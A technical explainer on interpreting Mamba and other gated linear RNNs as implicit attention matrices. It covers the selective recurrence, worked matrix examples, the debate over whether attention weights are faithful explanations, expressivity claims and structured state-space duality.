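# Reading Mamba and gated linear RNNs as implicit attention matrices

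## Attention maps, recurrent layers and the question of faithfulness

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. This requires carrying information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the transformer, the design behind most large language models, attention layers carry this information. For each token, they calculate a set of weights over the earlier tokens and add up information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. The weights form a square grid, which researchers plot as an attention map to show which words the model used for a prediction.

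Gated linear recurrent neural networks (gated linear RNNs), such as Mamba, RWKV and Griffin, do the same job as attention without computing attention weights. Their layers pass a summary of the past, called the state, from one token to the next. The state has a fixed size, and each update is linear in the previous state, with coefficients that depend on the input. In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) showed that the recurrence inside Mamba is exactly equal to multiplication by a matrix with one weight for each pair of tokens, called the implicit attention matrix. This equality does not settle whether the matrix identifies the tokens that caused a prediction, a question researchers have debated for transformers since 2019.

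### What a layer does to a sequence

Each token enters the model as a vector of D numbers. A text of L tokens therefore becomes a table with L rows and D columns, and each column is called a channel. A layer turns this table into another of the same shape, and a model stacks many layers. A Mamba model with 370 million parameters has 48 layers and D = 1024, according to *LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025). Image models work the same way, with patches of the picture as tokens.

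A skip connection adds each layer's input to its output. A token's own vector therefore survives even where the layer contributes nothing, and any account of influence across several layers has to include this direct path. Most operations in these models process each token separately, and an attention map describes only the few that mix tokens.

### Attention with and without the softmax

Softmax attention starts from three linear projections of each token's vector: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The layer compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$ up to and including $i$, and returns

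$$y_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i^\top k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the queries and keys. The softmax is the exponential followed by the division. It makes every weight positive and makes each row of weights add up to one, so that two tokens with scores of 0 and 1.1 get weights of about 0.25 and 0.75. The restriction to $j\le i$ is the causal mask. It leaves the grid lower-triangular, since no token receives anything from the tokens after it. A transformer layer runs several of these calculations side by side, in what the field calls heads, and each head has its own map.

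The cost of all these comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. To avoid it, Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, dropped the exponential and used a product $\phi(q_i)^\top\phi(k_j)$ in its place, where $\phi$ is a simple function with positive outputs. The query then stands outside the sum over earlier tokens, so the layer can keep a running total:

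$$S_i=S_{i-1}+\phi(k_i)\,v_i^\top,\qquad z_i=z_{i-1}+\phi(k_i),\qquad y_i=\frac{S_i^\top\phi(q_i)}{\phi(q_i)^\top z_i}.$$

This is linear attention. The matrix $S_i$ stays the same size as the text grows, and on very long sequences the model generated output up to 4,000 times faster than an ordinary transformer. The layer is a recurrent network, but it is also attention, because expanding the running total gives one weight for each pair of tokens. Softmax attention does not fit into a finite state in this way, because the $\phi$ that reproduces the exponential exactly has infinitely many dimensions.

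### The selective recurrence and the Mamba block

Linear attention in this form has no means of forgetting, since whatever a token writes into $S$ stays there. State-space layers add a decay. For a single channel, where $x_t$ is that channel's number at token $t$, they compute

$$h_t=A_t h_{t-1}+B_t x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t h_t.$$

The state $h_t$ holds N numbers. $A_t$ sets how much of the old state survives, $B_t$ sets how strongly the new token enters, and $C_t$ sets how the state turns into an output. In Mamba, $A_t$ is diagonal, so each of the N numbers decays at its own rate. A factor of 0.9 applied for ten steps leaves about 35% of the original value.

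Earlier state-space models used the same three coefficients at every step. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, made them depend on the current token, and this is what "selective" means; the layer's short name is S6. Linear projections of the token give $B_t$, $C_t$ and a positive step size $\Delta_t$, which in turn sets the decay through $A_t=\exp(\Delta_t A)$, with $A$ a learned parameter. A large $\Delta_t$ clears the state and writes in the current token. A $\Delta_t$ near zero leaves the state alone and skips the token. In the simplest case, with one number in the state, the rule becomes

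$$h_t=(1-g_t)\,h_{t-1}+g_t x_t,$$

where the gate $g_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on $x_t$.

Gu and Dao tested selectivity on a copying task in which the tokens to remember are randomly spaced among filler. A state-space layer with fixed coefficients reached 18.3% accuracy, and the selective version reached 97.0%. Inside the full Mamba block, the figures were 56.4% and 99.8%.

Selectivity also makes explanation harder because each token enters the calculation twice, as content that the layer writes into the state and as the source of the coefficients. A full stop that contributes little content could still strongly affect the output by clearing the state. Softmax attention has a milder version of the same problem, because each token's key appears in the denominator of every other token's weight.

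The recurrence is only one step in a Mamba block. With $u$ for the block's input and $\odot$ for multiplication number by number, the whole is

$$\hat{x}=\mathrm{SiLU}(\mathrm{Conv}(W_x u)),\qquad \hat z=\mathrm{SiLU}(W_z u),\qquad y=W_o\,(\mathrm{S6}(\hat x)\odot \hat z).$$

A linear layer first widens each token's vector to twice its length. A short convolution then blends each token with the few tokens just before it. The result passes through SiLU, an activation function that multiplies each number by its own sigmoid (a value between 0 and 1) and so damps negative numbers, and then through the selective recurrence. A second branch, with its own linear layer and SiLU, supplies the gate $\hat z$, which scales the recurrence's output. The output layer $W_o$ brings the result back to D channels, and the skip connection adds $u$. Tokens mix only in the convolution and the recurrence, but the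 gate can still shrink the recurrence's output almost to zero. Mamba-2, the successor, simplifies $A_t$ to a single number times the identity matrix, computes the recurrence's coefficients directly from the block's input, and adds a normalisation step after the gate. RWKV and Griffin differ in detail, but Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, found the same basic parts in both: a linear recurrence, a gate, and some mixing of neighbouring tokens.

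Large models now contain such layers, mostly alongside attention. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H and IBM's Granite 4.0 (both 2025) use many Mamba-2 layers and a few attention layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) and Qwen3.5 (2026) and Moonshot's Kimi Linear (2025) combine attention with delta-rule layers. Delta-rule layers are linear recurrences that subtract what the state already returns for a key before writing a new value under it. RWKV-7 (2025) uses a form of the delta rule and has no attention. Pitorro and Treviso note that hybrids often outperform models built from one kind of layer. Ordinary attention maps of a hybrid omit its recurrent layers, which are the majority in the hybrids named here.

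### The dispute over attention as explanation

Attention maps became popular because they looked informative. Kadem and Zheng's review of the field, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), describes early work on heads that link a verb to its object, such as "baked" to "cake", or a pronoun to the person it refers to. Researchers have since used the maps to outline objects in images without detailed labels and to build domain knowledge into training. Ali and colleagues wanted the same tools for Mamba, and worried that without them the models would be harder to debug and would be kept out of socially sensitive uses.

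All this assumes that a high weight marks an influential token. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this assumption in *Attention is not Explanation*. Their main models passed a text through a bidirectional LSTM, an older and nonlinear kind of recurrent network, then weighted the LSTM's hidden states by attention and made a prediction from the weighted sum. They reasoned that if the weights explained the prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

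Neither held consistently. On IMDB film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients (how much the output moves when a word's input moves slightly) averaged 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On a set of newsgroup posts it was about 0.1. Attention correlated similarly weakly with the effect of removing words one at a time. Jain and Wallace also searched for alternative weights that left the output unchanged, and often found them. In one negative review, the original weights fell mainly on "waste" and the alternative weights on "was", but the prediction was the same. Randomly shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

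When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that handles each word separately, the correlation on IMDB rose to about 0.65. This is probably because the LSTM's hidden state at "waste" already contains information about the surrounding words, so the weight on that position doesn't apply to that word alone. The same is true of every position in the upper layers of Mamba or a transformer. Jain and Wallace calculated the gradients with the attention weights held fixed while the input changed. Anyone who applies an implicit attention matrix to a changed input must also choose whether to hold the matrix fixed or recompute it.

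In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the network that produces them and searched for alternative weights separately for each text. Their success was unsurprising, because they could adjust one score per word and had to reproduce only a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false, which they summarized as "Existence does not Entail Exclusivity".

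They offered four tests. Setting all attention weights equal barely lowered performance on two news datasets (on one, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.960 instead of 0.964), so those datasets could not be used to draw conclusions about attention. Retraining with different random seeds showed how much the weights vary by chance. A third test used the learned weights in a much simpler model that processes each word without context. On hospital records labelled for diabetes, that model scored 0.753 with the LSTM's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights. The LSTM's weights evidently contained information about which words matter.

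In the last test, the fairest version of the original challenge, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions with different attention. On IMDB the second model classified as well as the first while its weights diverged considerably, though by less than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested. Weights like these also guided the simple model poorly on most datasets. The reply therefore supported the claim that attention weights mean something, but not the claim that they give the one true account of a prediction, as Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged.

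### Faithfulness and plausibility

Much of the disagreement came from two meanings of "explanation". *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. A map that highlights "waste" in a negative review is plausible whether or not the model relied on that word.

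Several of Jacovi and Goldberg's recommendations matter for judging implicit attention. People should not rate explanations for faithfulness, because they can only judge whether an explanation looks sensible. Human labels of the right answer have the same problem, since a model may base its output on the wrong part of the input, and a faithful map would then show that part. Claims that a model is interpretable by design need the same testing as any others. Heat maps are usually tested by erasure, which means removing the highest-ranked tokens to see whether the prediction changes, or the lowest-ranked to see whether it stays the same. Such maps assume that each token contributes independently of the others, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg describe but do not endorse. They also expect every method to fail in some cases, so they recommend measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models,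 tasks and inputs.

### Where the matter stands in 2025 and 2026

Newer work on transformers gives reasons both to use attention weights and to distrust them in raw form. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) predicted how much a model's answer would change if parts of its context were removed. Averaging the weights over all heads predicted this poorly for Phi-3.5-mini. They then used actual removals, 32 for each of 2,000 training examples, to learn one coefficient per head for how informative it was. The weighted combination matched methods that run many removals for every new text.

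Attention maps can mislead partly because large weights often fall on tokens that contribute little. In LLaMA and other common models, the first token frequently gets the largest weight in 98% of heads, according to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey of such tokens, which are called "sinks". The value vector at a sink is close to zero, so even a large weight adds little to the output. In experiments on models that take both images and text, removing a sink in the image changed the attention map but left the answers nearly the same (*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, 2026).

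An input position can also have a large causal effect while receiving little attention. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studies a transformer for a number-theory task, in which input positions correspond to whole numbers. The attention map correctly indicated that primes mattered, but not which ones. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity at individual positions, the position for 31 had the largest effect, though it received almost no attention. The position for 11 was one of the two that received the most attention, but it was not among the top ten by effect.

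Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the attention weights on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24% and found no net improvement in prediction in any of four models. This is limited evidence because all the models had under 3.5 billion parameters, two of them got only two runs each, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens. Modestly raising attention in every head at once also gives little evidence of what any single head does.

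Kadem and Zheng conclude that maps are good for suggesting hypotheses, which then have to be tested with interventions. They also point out that interventions can mislead, because when two components do the same job, removing either one changes little and both look unimportant. There is also no agreed measure of faithfulness. The November 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results.

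Wolf and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace's result but proceed anyway, arguing that explanation methods for transformers already rely heavily on attention matrices. Setting the fourth token's column to zero in a recurrent layer's exact matrix for a ten-token text gives a prediction of what the layer would output without that token. Actually deleting the token also removes the decay it applied to the first three tokens, and in higher layers it changes the coefficients of later tokens, because their vectors contained information from the deleted token. The prediction can therefore be wrong even though the original matrix reproduced the layer's output exactly.

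## Unrolling the selective recurrence into a matrix

The selective recurrence defines each state in terms of the one before it. Replacing the earlier state with its own formula, again and again, removes the state altogether and leaves each output as a weighted sum of inputs. For one channel whose state starts at zero, the first three steps are

$$\begin{aligned}h_1&=B_1x_1,\\ h_2&=A_2B_1x_1+B_2x_2,\\ h_3&=A_3A_2B_1x_1+A_3B_2x_2+B_3x_3.\end{aligned}$$

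Every new token multiplies the whole existing state by its own decay coefficient, so the first token's contribution carries $A_2$ after the second step and $A_3A_2$ after the third. The output at token $i$ is $C_ih_i$. The weight of input $x_j$ in output $y_i$ is therefore

$$\alpha_{ij}=C_i\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i}A_k\Big)B_j\qquad\text{for } j\le i,$$

and zero for tokens that come after $i$. These weights fill a lower-triangular matrix with L rows and L columns, and the channel's whole output is $y=\alpha x$. Ali and colleagues derived the matrix this way in order to explain Mamba's predictions. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, reached the same formula while looking for faster algorithms, and went on to show when such a layer is exactly a form of attention. The same unrolling appears for Mamba-2 in *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026), which concerns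 models that take video and text.

This matrix, the S6-only map, covers only the recurrence in the Mamba block. Its input $x$ has already passed through the short convolution, and the gate acts on its output afterwards. Wolf and colleagues fold the convolution and gate into a larger matrix. Mamba also adds a learned multiple of $x_i$ directly to $y_i$. *Demystify Mamba in Vision* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes this shortcut in its version of the recurrence, while Ali and colleagues leave it out. Including it would add the same constant to every diagonal entry of a channel's matrix, changing only how much each token contributes to its own output.

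### A three-token example

Suppose that the state is a single number and that the layer has computed $A_2=0.5$, $A_3=0.8$, $B=(1,2,-1)$ and $C=(1,1,2)$ for a three-token input. ($A_1$ plays no part, because there is nothing in the state before the first token.) The weight of the first token in the third output is $2\times0.8\times0.5\times1=0.8$. The other entries follow in the same way:

$$\alpha=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&2&0\\0.8&3.2&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

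For the input $x=(3,1,2)$, multiplying by the matrix gives $y=(3,\,3.5,\,1.6)$. The recurrence gives the same answer. Its states are $3$, $0.5\times3+2\times1=3.5$ and $0.8\times3.5-1\times2=0.8$, and multiplying these by 1, 1 and 2 respectively gives 3, 3.5 and 1.6.

The matrix splits the last output into 2.4 from the first token, 3.2 from the second and −4 from the third. The correct total doesn't justify this split by itself, because the row $(0,0,0.8)$ also gives 1.6, as do infinitely many others. Jain and Wallace used the same non-uniqueness when they searched for alternative attention weights. The row from $\alpha$ is better justified than the others because each term follows one token's content through the recurrence. The first token adds 3 to the state, the decays reduce it to 1.5 and then 1.2, and the read coefficient doubles it to 2.4. However, this explanation treats the coefficients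 as given, even though the layer also computed them from the tokens.

### Query, decay factor and key

The coefficient $C_i$ depends on the receiving token and $B_j$ on the source token, so they correspond to the query and the key in attention, with $x_j$ as the value. Han and colleagues use this correspondence to write the two calculations side by side and treat the selective recurrence as modified linear attention. The most important modification for the matrix is the decay factor, the product of coefficients between the query and the key.

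In Mamba, each decay coefficient is $\exp(\Delta_kA)$, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. The write coefficient $B_j$ is itself the step size $\Delta_j$ times a linear projection of the token, here $b_j$. Substituting both gives

$$\alpha_{ij}=C_i\,\exp\Big(A\sum_{k=j+1}^{i}\Delta_k\Big)\,\Delta_j b_j .$$

Since $A$ is negative, the exponential lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the step sizes add up. The sum works like a distance between the two tokens, measured in step sizes instead of positions. A hundred filler tokens with $\Delta$ close to zero add little to this distance, while a single token with a very large $\Delta$ adds so much that the earlier token has almost no effect on the later one.

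The parentheses in the 2024 preprint by Ali and colleagues put $A$ outside the exponential, which cannot be right. The version they published in July 2025, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), puts $A$ inside. With $A=-1$, the decays of 0.5 and 0.8 in the example come from step sizes of about 0.69 and 0.22, and $\exp(-0.92)$ gives the correct factor of 0.4. The preprint's formula gives $-\exp(0.92)$, about −2.5, so a token's influence would change sign and then grow as more tokens followed it.

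Ali and colleagues also offer a simplified, approximate version of the formula. Mamba computes $\Delta$ by passing a raw score through softplus, a smooth function that is always positive. The simplification replaces softplus with ReLU, which turns every negative score into zero, so tokens with negative scores neither enter the state nor shrink it. This makes the formula easier to read, but the small decays it omits can accumulate. With $A=-1$, a token with a raw score of −2 has a $\Delta$ of about 0.13 and removes 12% of the state. After ten such tokens, only 28% of the state remains, whereas the simplified formula would keep all of it.

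### Differences from softmax attention

Softmax weights are always positive, but the entries of $\alpha$ can have either sign because $B$ and $C$ come from linear projections. In the example, the third token has a weight of −2 in its own output, so a larger $x_3$ would lower $y_3$ if the coefficients stayed the same. The sign of an entry alone does not determine whether the token raised or lowered the output, because $x_j$ can also be negative.

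The rows also need not sum to one. In the example they sum to 1, 2.5 and 2. A softmax output is a weighted average of the values, so it stays within their range, but the second output here, 3.5, is larger than either of the inputs that produced it. Han and colleagues point out that in attention without normalisation, doubling the length of a token's vector also doubles its keys, so the token gets a higher score from every query whether or not it is relevant. Because the rows are not normalised, a weight of 0.8 in an S6-only map may dominate one row and be negligible in another.

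The decay factor is a more fundamental difference, because it depends on every token between the source and the receiver. Suppose we replace only the second token, and this lowers $A_2$ from 0.5 to 0.1. The first token's weight in the third output falls from 0.8 to 0.16, while the third token's weight remains −2. In softmax attention, the same replacement would change both weights through the shared denominator, but their ratio would stay the same. A softmax entry mainly reflects how well two tokens match, while an entry of $\alpha$ also depends on the tokens between them.

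Han and colleagues describe two effects of the decay. It shrinks the old state at every step, so recent tokens get much more weight, and it makes the layer sensitive to order. Without decay, swapping the first two inputs would leave every output from the third onwards unchanged. The decay also makes forgetting permanent. Once a token's share of the state is close to zero, no later query can recover it from that layer, whereas a softmax head can give a token almost no weight for hundreds of steps and then attend to it again.

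### How many matrices a layer contains

A real Mamba channel has N numbers in its state. Because the decay is diagonal, these numbers never mix, and the formula applies to each of them separately. The channel's matrix is the sum

$$\alpha_{ij}=\sum_{m=1}^{N}C_i[m]\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i}A_k[m]\Big)B_j[m],$$

where $[m]$ picks out the $m$-th number. Ali and colleagues call the N terms inner attention matrices.

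The inner matrices can have very different spans. Gu and Dao initialize $A$ to −1, −2, −3 and so on. With N = 16 and a step size of 0.1, the slowest-decaying number in the state keeps 90% of its content at each token and the fastest keeps 20%. After ten tokens, the slowest still holds 37% and the fastest practically nothing. The terms can also cancel, so a token may have a weight near zero in one output while the state still contains it. A later token with a different $C$ can raise that weight again.

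Ali and colleagues compare Mamba with transformers using two small image models. One is the tiny version of the Mamba-based model from *Vision Mamba* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2024), whose recurrence has 384 channels. The other is DeiT-Tiny, a transformer of similar size with 3 heads per layer. Each channel has N inner matrices and each head has one, so the ratio of matrices per layer is $384N/3=128N$, which Ali and colleagues round to 100N. Zhu and colleagues set N to 16, which gives each layer of their model 6,144 inner matrices in one of its two scan directions, about 2,000 times the 3 in a DeiT-Tiny layer.

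This number makes the difference look bigger than it is. The score in an attention head is also a sum of products, 64 of them in DeiT-Tiny, and those aren't usually counted as separate matrices. If one counts only the complete matrices that multiply an input, the ratio is 128. The 384 channels also aren't independent. As Ali and colleagues note, they all use the same query and projection $b_j$ and differ only in $A$ and $\Delta$, so the maps follow a common pattern. According to Dao and Gu, Mamba-2 typically applies one matrix to a group of 64 or 128 channels, while the original Mamba has one matrix per channel. With groups of 64, a layer of 384 channels would have six distinct matrices.

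Even so, writing out all the matrices takes a lot of computation. The tiny Vision Mamba model splits an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and adds one token for classification. Over 24 layers, 384 channels and two directions, the complete matrices contain about 360 million entries that can be nonzero. Explaining a single output takes much less computation because it needs only one row of each matrix. Ali and colleagues compute such a row from right to left, multiplying by one more decay coefficient at each step instead of recomputing the whole product. The computation per layer then grows in proportion to the length of the input rather than its square.

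### Fixed and input-dependent mixing

Mamba is not the only sequence layer that can be written as a matrix. Ali and colleagues classify earlier layers by how their matrices depend on the input. S4, the state-space layer from which Mamba descends, has fixed coefficients, so its weights are $CA^{i-j}B$ and depend only on the distance between two tokens. With $A=0.5$, $B=1$ and $C=2$, the first three rows are $(2)$, $(1,2)$ and $(0.5,1,2)$ for every text. This matrix is exact, but it is nearly useless for explaining a particular prediction because it doesn't change with the input.

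*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) proposed Hyena, a replacement for attention that alternates long convolutions with gates. Training fixes the convolution weights, and the layer computes the gates from the input. After one round of convolution and gating, the weight from token $j$ to token $i$ is $g_ih_{i-j}$, where $h$ now stands for the convolution weights and $g_i$ for the gate at the receiving token. The gate scales a whole row but cannot change the relative weights of the source tokens within it. Ali and colleagues therefore describe Hyena as fixed mixing with input-dependent gating. They place only S6 and attention in the last category, in which the mixing itself depends on the input.

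Poli and colleagues describe their own matrix differently, as one whose entries are functions of the input. The two descriptions are compatible for a single round, which is the case that Ali and colleagues analyse. With two rounds, the weight becomes

$$\alpha_{ij}=g_i\sum_{k=j}^{i}h'_{i-k}\,f_k\,h_{k-j},$$

where $h'$ holds the second convolution's weights and $f_k$ is the first gate at token $k$. The division of weight within a row now depends on the tokens between $j$ and $i$, much as it does in S6. "Fixed mixing" is then true of the convolutions but not of the layer as a whole. What still separates the two designs is that Hyena adds up routes through the intermediate tokens, while S6 multiplies their decays. A closed gate in Hyena blocks only the routes that pass through its position. One S6 token with a decay near zero erases everything before it.

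This difference seems to matter on Gu and Dao's copying task. Hyena's layer reached 30.1% accuracy in one block design and 28.4% in Mamba's, while S6 was nearly perfect in both. Gu and Dao argue that Hyena does poorly because a gate acts on each position separately and so cannot adjust to varying gaps between tokens. Ali and colleagues hypothesize that input-dependent mixing is crucial for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, but they do not test this.

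### Can Mamba compute more than attention?

If S6 is a kind of attention with an added decay, it might be strictly more powerful than attention. Ali and colleagues state a theorem to this effect, but their proof supports a much narrower claim. According to the theorem, one S6 channel can express every function that a single attention head can, but a single head cannot express every function of an S6 layer.

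The argument that S6 includes attention assumes that queries, keys, values and states are all single numbers. It sets every decay to 1 and drops the softmax, on the grounds that the softmax normalises values and does not add expressive power. This leaves linear attention, which the recurrence reproduces exactly. But the softmax does add expressive power, because no finite state can reproduce its exponential exactly. The restriction to single numbers also hides a requirement on state size. In general, an S6 channel needs 64 numbers in its state to imitate a linear-attention head whose queries and keys have 64 numbers each, and the channels in Vision Mamba have 16.

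For the other direction, Ali and colleagues use a task they call "count in row". The input is a sequence of zeros and ones, and the output at each position is the length of the unbroken run of ones ending there. For 1, 1, 0, 1, the correct output is 1, 2, 0, 1. In the printed proof that S6 can do this, they set the decay coefficient, which gates the old state, to 1 and arrive at $h_t=h_{t-1}+x_t$. This is a running total, which gives 1, 2, 2, 3. They assert that the state returns to zero whenever the input is zero, but the equation does not reset it. The ACL version contains the same error.

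The claim itself is correct, and the repair is small. If the gate equals the input, the recurrence becomes

$$h_t=x_th_{t-1}+x_t,$$

which adds one for each 1 and resets to zero at each 0. Ali and colleagues may have meant this, since their "1" could denote the weight of a projection applied to the input and not the value of the gate. In an actual Mamba layer, the decay lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the layer could only approximate the count.

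The corrected example also shows that an exact matrix can fail to reveal a cause. With the write and read coefficients set to 1, the fourth row of the matrix for 1, 1, 0, 1 is $(0,0,1,1)$. The third token contributes nothing to the fourth output, because its weight multiplies an input of zero. But that token erases the two ones before it, which is why the count is 1 instead of 4. If we change it to 1 but keep the matrix fixed, we predict an output of 2. Rerunning the recurrence gives 4, because the third token no longer erases the earlier ones.

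The proof that attention fails at this task assumes that the head has no information about positions. The sequences 0, 1, 1 and 1, 0, 1 contain the same tokens and end in the same one, so such a head must give the same final output for both, although the correct answers are 2 and 1. Practical transformers do supply information about order. A head that received each token's position could put nearly all its weight on the most recent zero and return that position, and the layer could then obtain the length of the run by subtraction. The lemma therefore has little bearing on practical transformers.

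*On the Expressivity of Selective State-Space Layers* (Cohen-Karlik, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, makes a more careful comparison. It replaces the exponential and softplus in S6 with polynomials, then compares the degree of the polynomial each layer can compute from its inputs. Each step of S6 multiplies by a decay coefficient that depends on the current token, so the degree of its output grows with the length of the sequence. One layer of linear attention has degree 3, and a stack of $n$ layers has degree at most $3^n$. Linear attention therefore needs at least seven layers to match the degree of a single S6 layer on 1,000 tokens.

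That gives input-dependent decay a real advantage over linear attention, but nearly all large transformers use softmax attention. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues also cite a result that state-space models and transformers are in the same complexity class, and theoretical and experimental evidence that state-space models are worse than transformers at copying their input.

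## When a state-space model is exactly a form of attention

Each weight $\alpha_{ij}=C_i\big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i}A_k\big)B_j$ in the unrolled recurrence would be an ordinary linear-attention score without its decay factor, the product of the $A_k$. *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos et al., 2020) showed that linear attention can be written as a recurrence. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024), titled in homage to it, extended the connection to recurrences with decay. Its result, structured state-space duality (SSD), describes a class of layers that can be computed as either a state-space model or masked attention, with the same output for every input. A footnote limits the title's claim to "certain flavors of attention", which do not include softmax attention.

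### Semiseparable matrices

SSD starts from a description of the matrices that recurrences can produce. The rank of a matrix is its number of linearly independent rows, so every row of a rank-1 matrix is a multiple of the same row. A lower-triangular matrix is N-semiseparable if every block on or below its diagonal has rank at most N.

Every state-space model with N numbers in its state multiplies its input by such a matrix. To see why, take a block whose rows belong to tokens from $m$ onwards and whose columns belong to tokens up to $m$. The decay product in each entry splits at token $m$:

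$$\alpha_{ij}=\big(C_iA_i\cdots A_{m+1}\big)\big(A_m\cdots A_{j+1}B_j\big).$$

The left bracket is a row of N numbers that doesn't depend on the source token $j$, and the right bracket is a column of N numbers that doesn't depend on the receiving token $i$. The block is therefore the product of a matrix with N columns and a matrix with N rows, and its rank is at most N. In the recurrence, the first $m$ tokens contribute to later outputs only through the N numbers in the state at token $m$.

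The three-token matrix worked out earlier came from a state with one number, so its blocks should have rank 1. Its lower-left block has the rows $(0.5,\,2)$ and $(0.8,\,3.2)$, and the second is 1.6 times the first.

Conversely, every N-semiseparable matrix has a recurrence with N numbers in its state that produces it. Dao and Gu took this result from the literature on structured matrices. *On Structured State-Space Duality* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves it by constructing the recurrence. State-space models and semiseparable matrices are thus two descriptions of the same maps. For T tokens, a computer can store such a matrix in roughly NT numbers and multiply by it in roughly NT steps. With 4,096 tokens and N = 64, that is about 260,000 numbers, while a full square matrix has nearly 17 million.

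### Structured masked attention

From the attention side, Dao and Gu begin with linear attention written for the whole text at once:

$$Y=(L\circ QK^\top)V.$$

The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ have one row per token, $\circ$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and $L$ is the mask. In causal linear attention, $L$ has ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it. This formula leaves out the denominator that Katharopoulos and colleagues used to make the weights in each row sum to one.

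The running total in *Transformers are RNNs* works with this mask because multiplying by a triangle of ones is the same as taking a running sum. Dao and Gu observed that any mask $L$ works if there is a fast way to multiply by it, and they call the resulting family structured masked attention. They also proved that if a layer of this kind can compute each new output from a bounded number of earlier results, its mask must be semiseparable.

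*Chimera* (2025) collects three well-known layers under one formula for the mask, $L_{ij}=a_{j+1}\cdots a_i$. They differ in the decay coefficients $a_k$:

| Layer | Decay at each token | What the mask entry depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 1 | Nothing: every earlier token counts fully |
| RetNet | A constant $\gamma$ | The distance between the two tokens |
| Mamba-2 | Computed from the token | The tokens after the source, up to the receiver |

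Chimera's own contribution is to derive such masks for data whose parts do not lie along a line.

### Scalar decay makes the two identical

The duality needs one assumption about the recurrence. At each token, all N numbers in the state must decay by the same factor, so that $A_k=a_kI$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. A matrix has to stay in its place between $C_i$ and $B_j$, but a single number can move to the front:

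$$\alpha_{ij}=C_i^\top\big(a_i\cdots a_{j+1}I\big)B_j=\underbrace{(a_{j+1}\cdots a_i)}_{L_{ij}}\;\underbrace{(C_i^\top B_j)}_{(CB^\top)_{ij}}.$$

On the diagonal the product is empty and $L_{ii}=1$. For the whole text, this gives

$$Y=(L\circ CB^\top)X,$$

which is masked attention with $C$ as the queries, $B$ as the keys and the input $X$ as the values. The same steps in reverse turn any masked attention with such an $L$ into a state-space model.

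For an example with two numbers in the state, keep the decays $a_2=0.5$ and $a_3=0.8$ and the input $x=(3,1,2)$ from before, and let

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The masked scores are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&1&0\\0.4&0.8&1\end{pmatrix}\circ\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\1&2&3\\2&1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&2&0\\0.8&0.8&3\end{pmatrix},$$

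and multiplying by $x$ gives the outputs 3, 3.5 and 9.2. The recurrence reaches the same outputs through the states $(3,0)$, $(1.5,1)$ and $(3.2,2.8)$. At the last token, for instance, $2\times3.2+1\times2.8=9.2$.

In the last row, the third token's query has a score of 2 with the first token and 1 with the second. Decay multiplies these scores by 0.4 and 0.8, so both tokens end up with a weight of 0.8. Dao and Gu see the mask as a replacement for the position information that transformers add to their tokens, except that the mask depends on the content of the text.

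### Two algorithms and a mixture of them

There is more than one way to compute this formula. Suppose a head has N numbers in each query and key and N channels of values. For T tokens, the attention form takes on the order of $T^2N$ multiplications, and the recurrence takes on the order of $TN^2$. With 4,096 tokens and N = 64, the recurrence needs about 64 times fewer multiplications.

Graphics processors complicate this comparison because they have special units for multiplying matrices. The attention form consists mostly of such multiplications, while the scan that Mamba uses to run its recurrence doesn't use these units. Dao and Gu therefore split the text into chunks of, for example, 64 tokens. For each chunk, they assume that the state starts empty, and compute the outputs with the attention form as well as the state at the end of the chunk. A short recurrence, with one step per chunk,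 combines these end states into the true states at the chunk boundaries. For each token, the algorithm then computes the contribution of the true state that entered its chunk and adds it to the output from the attention form.

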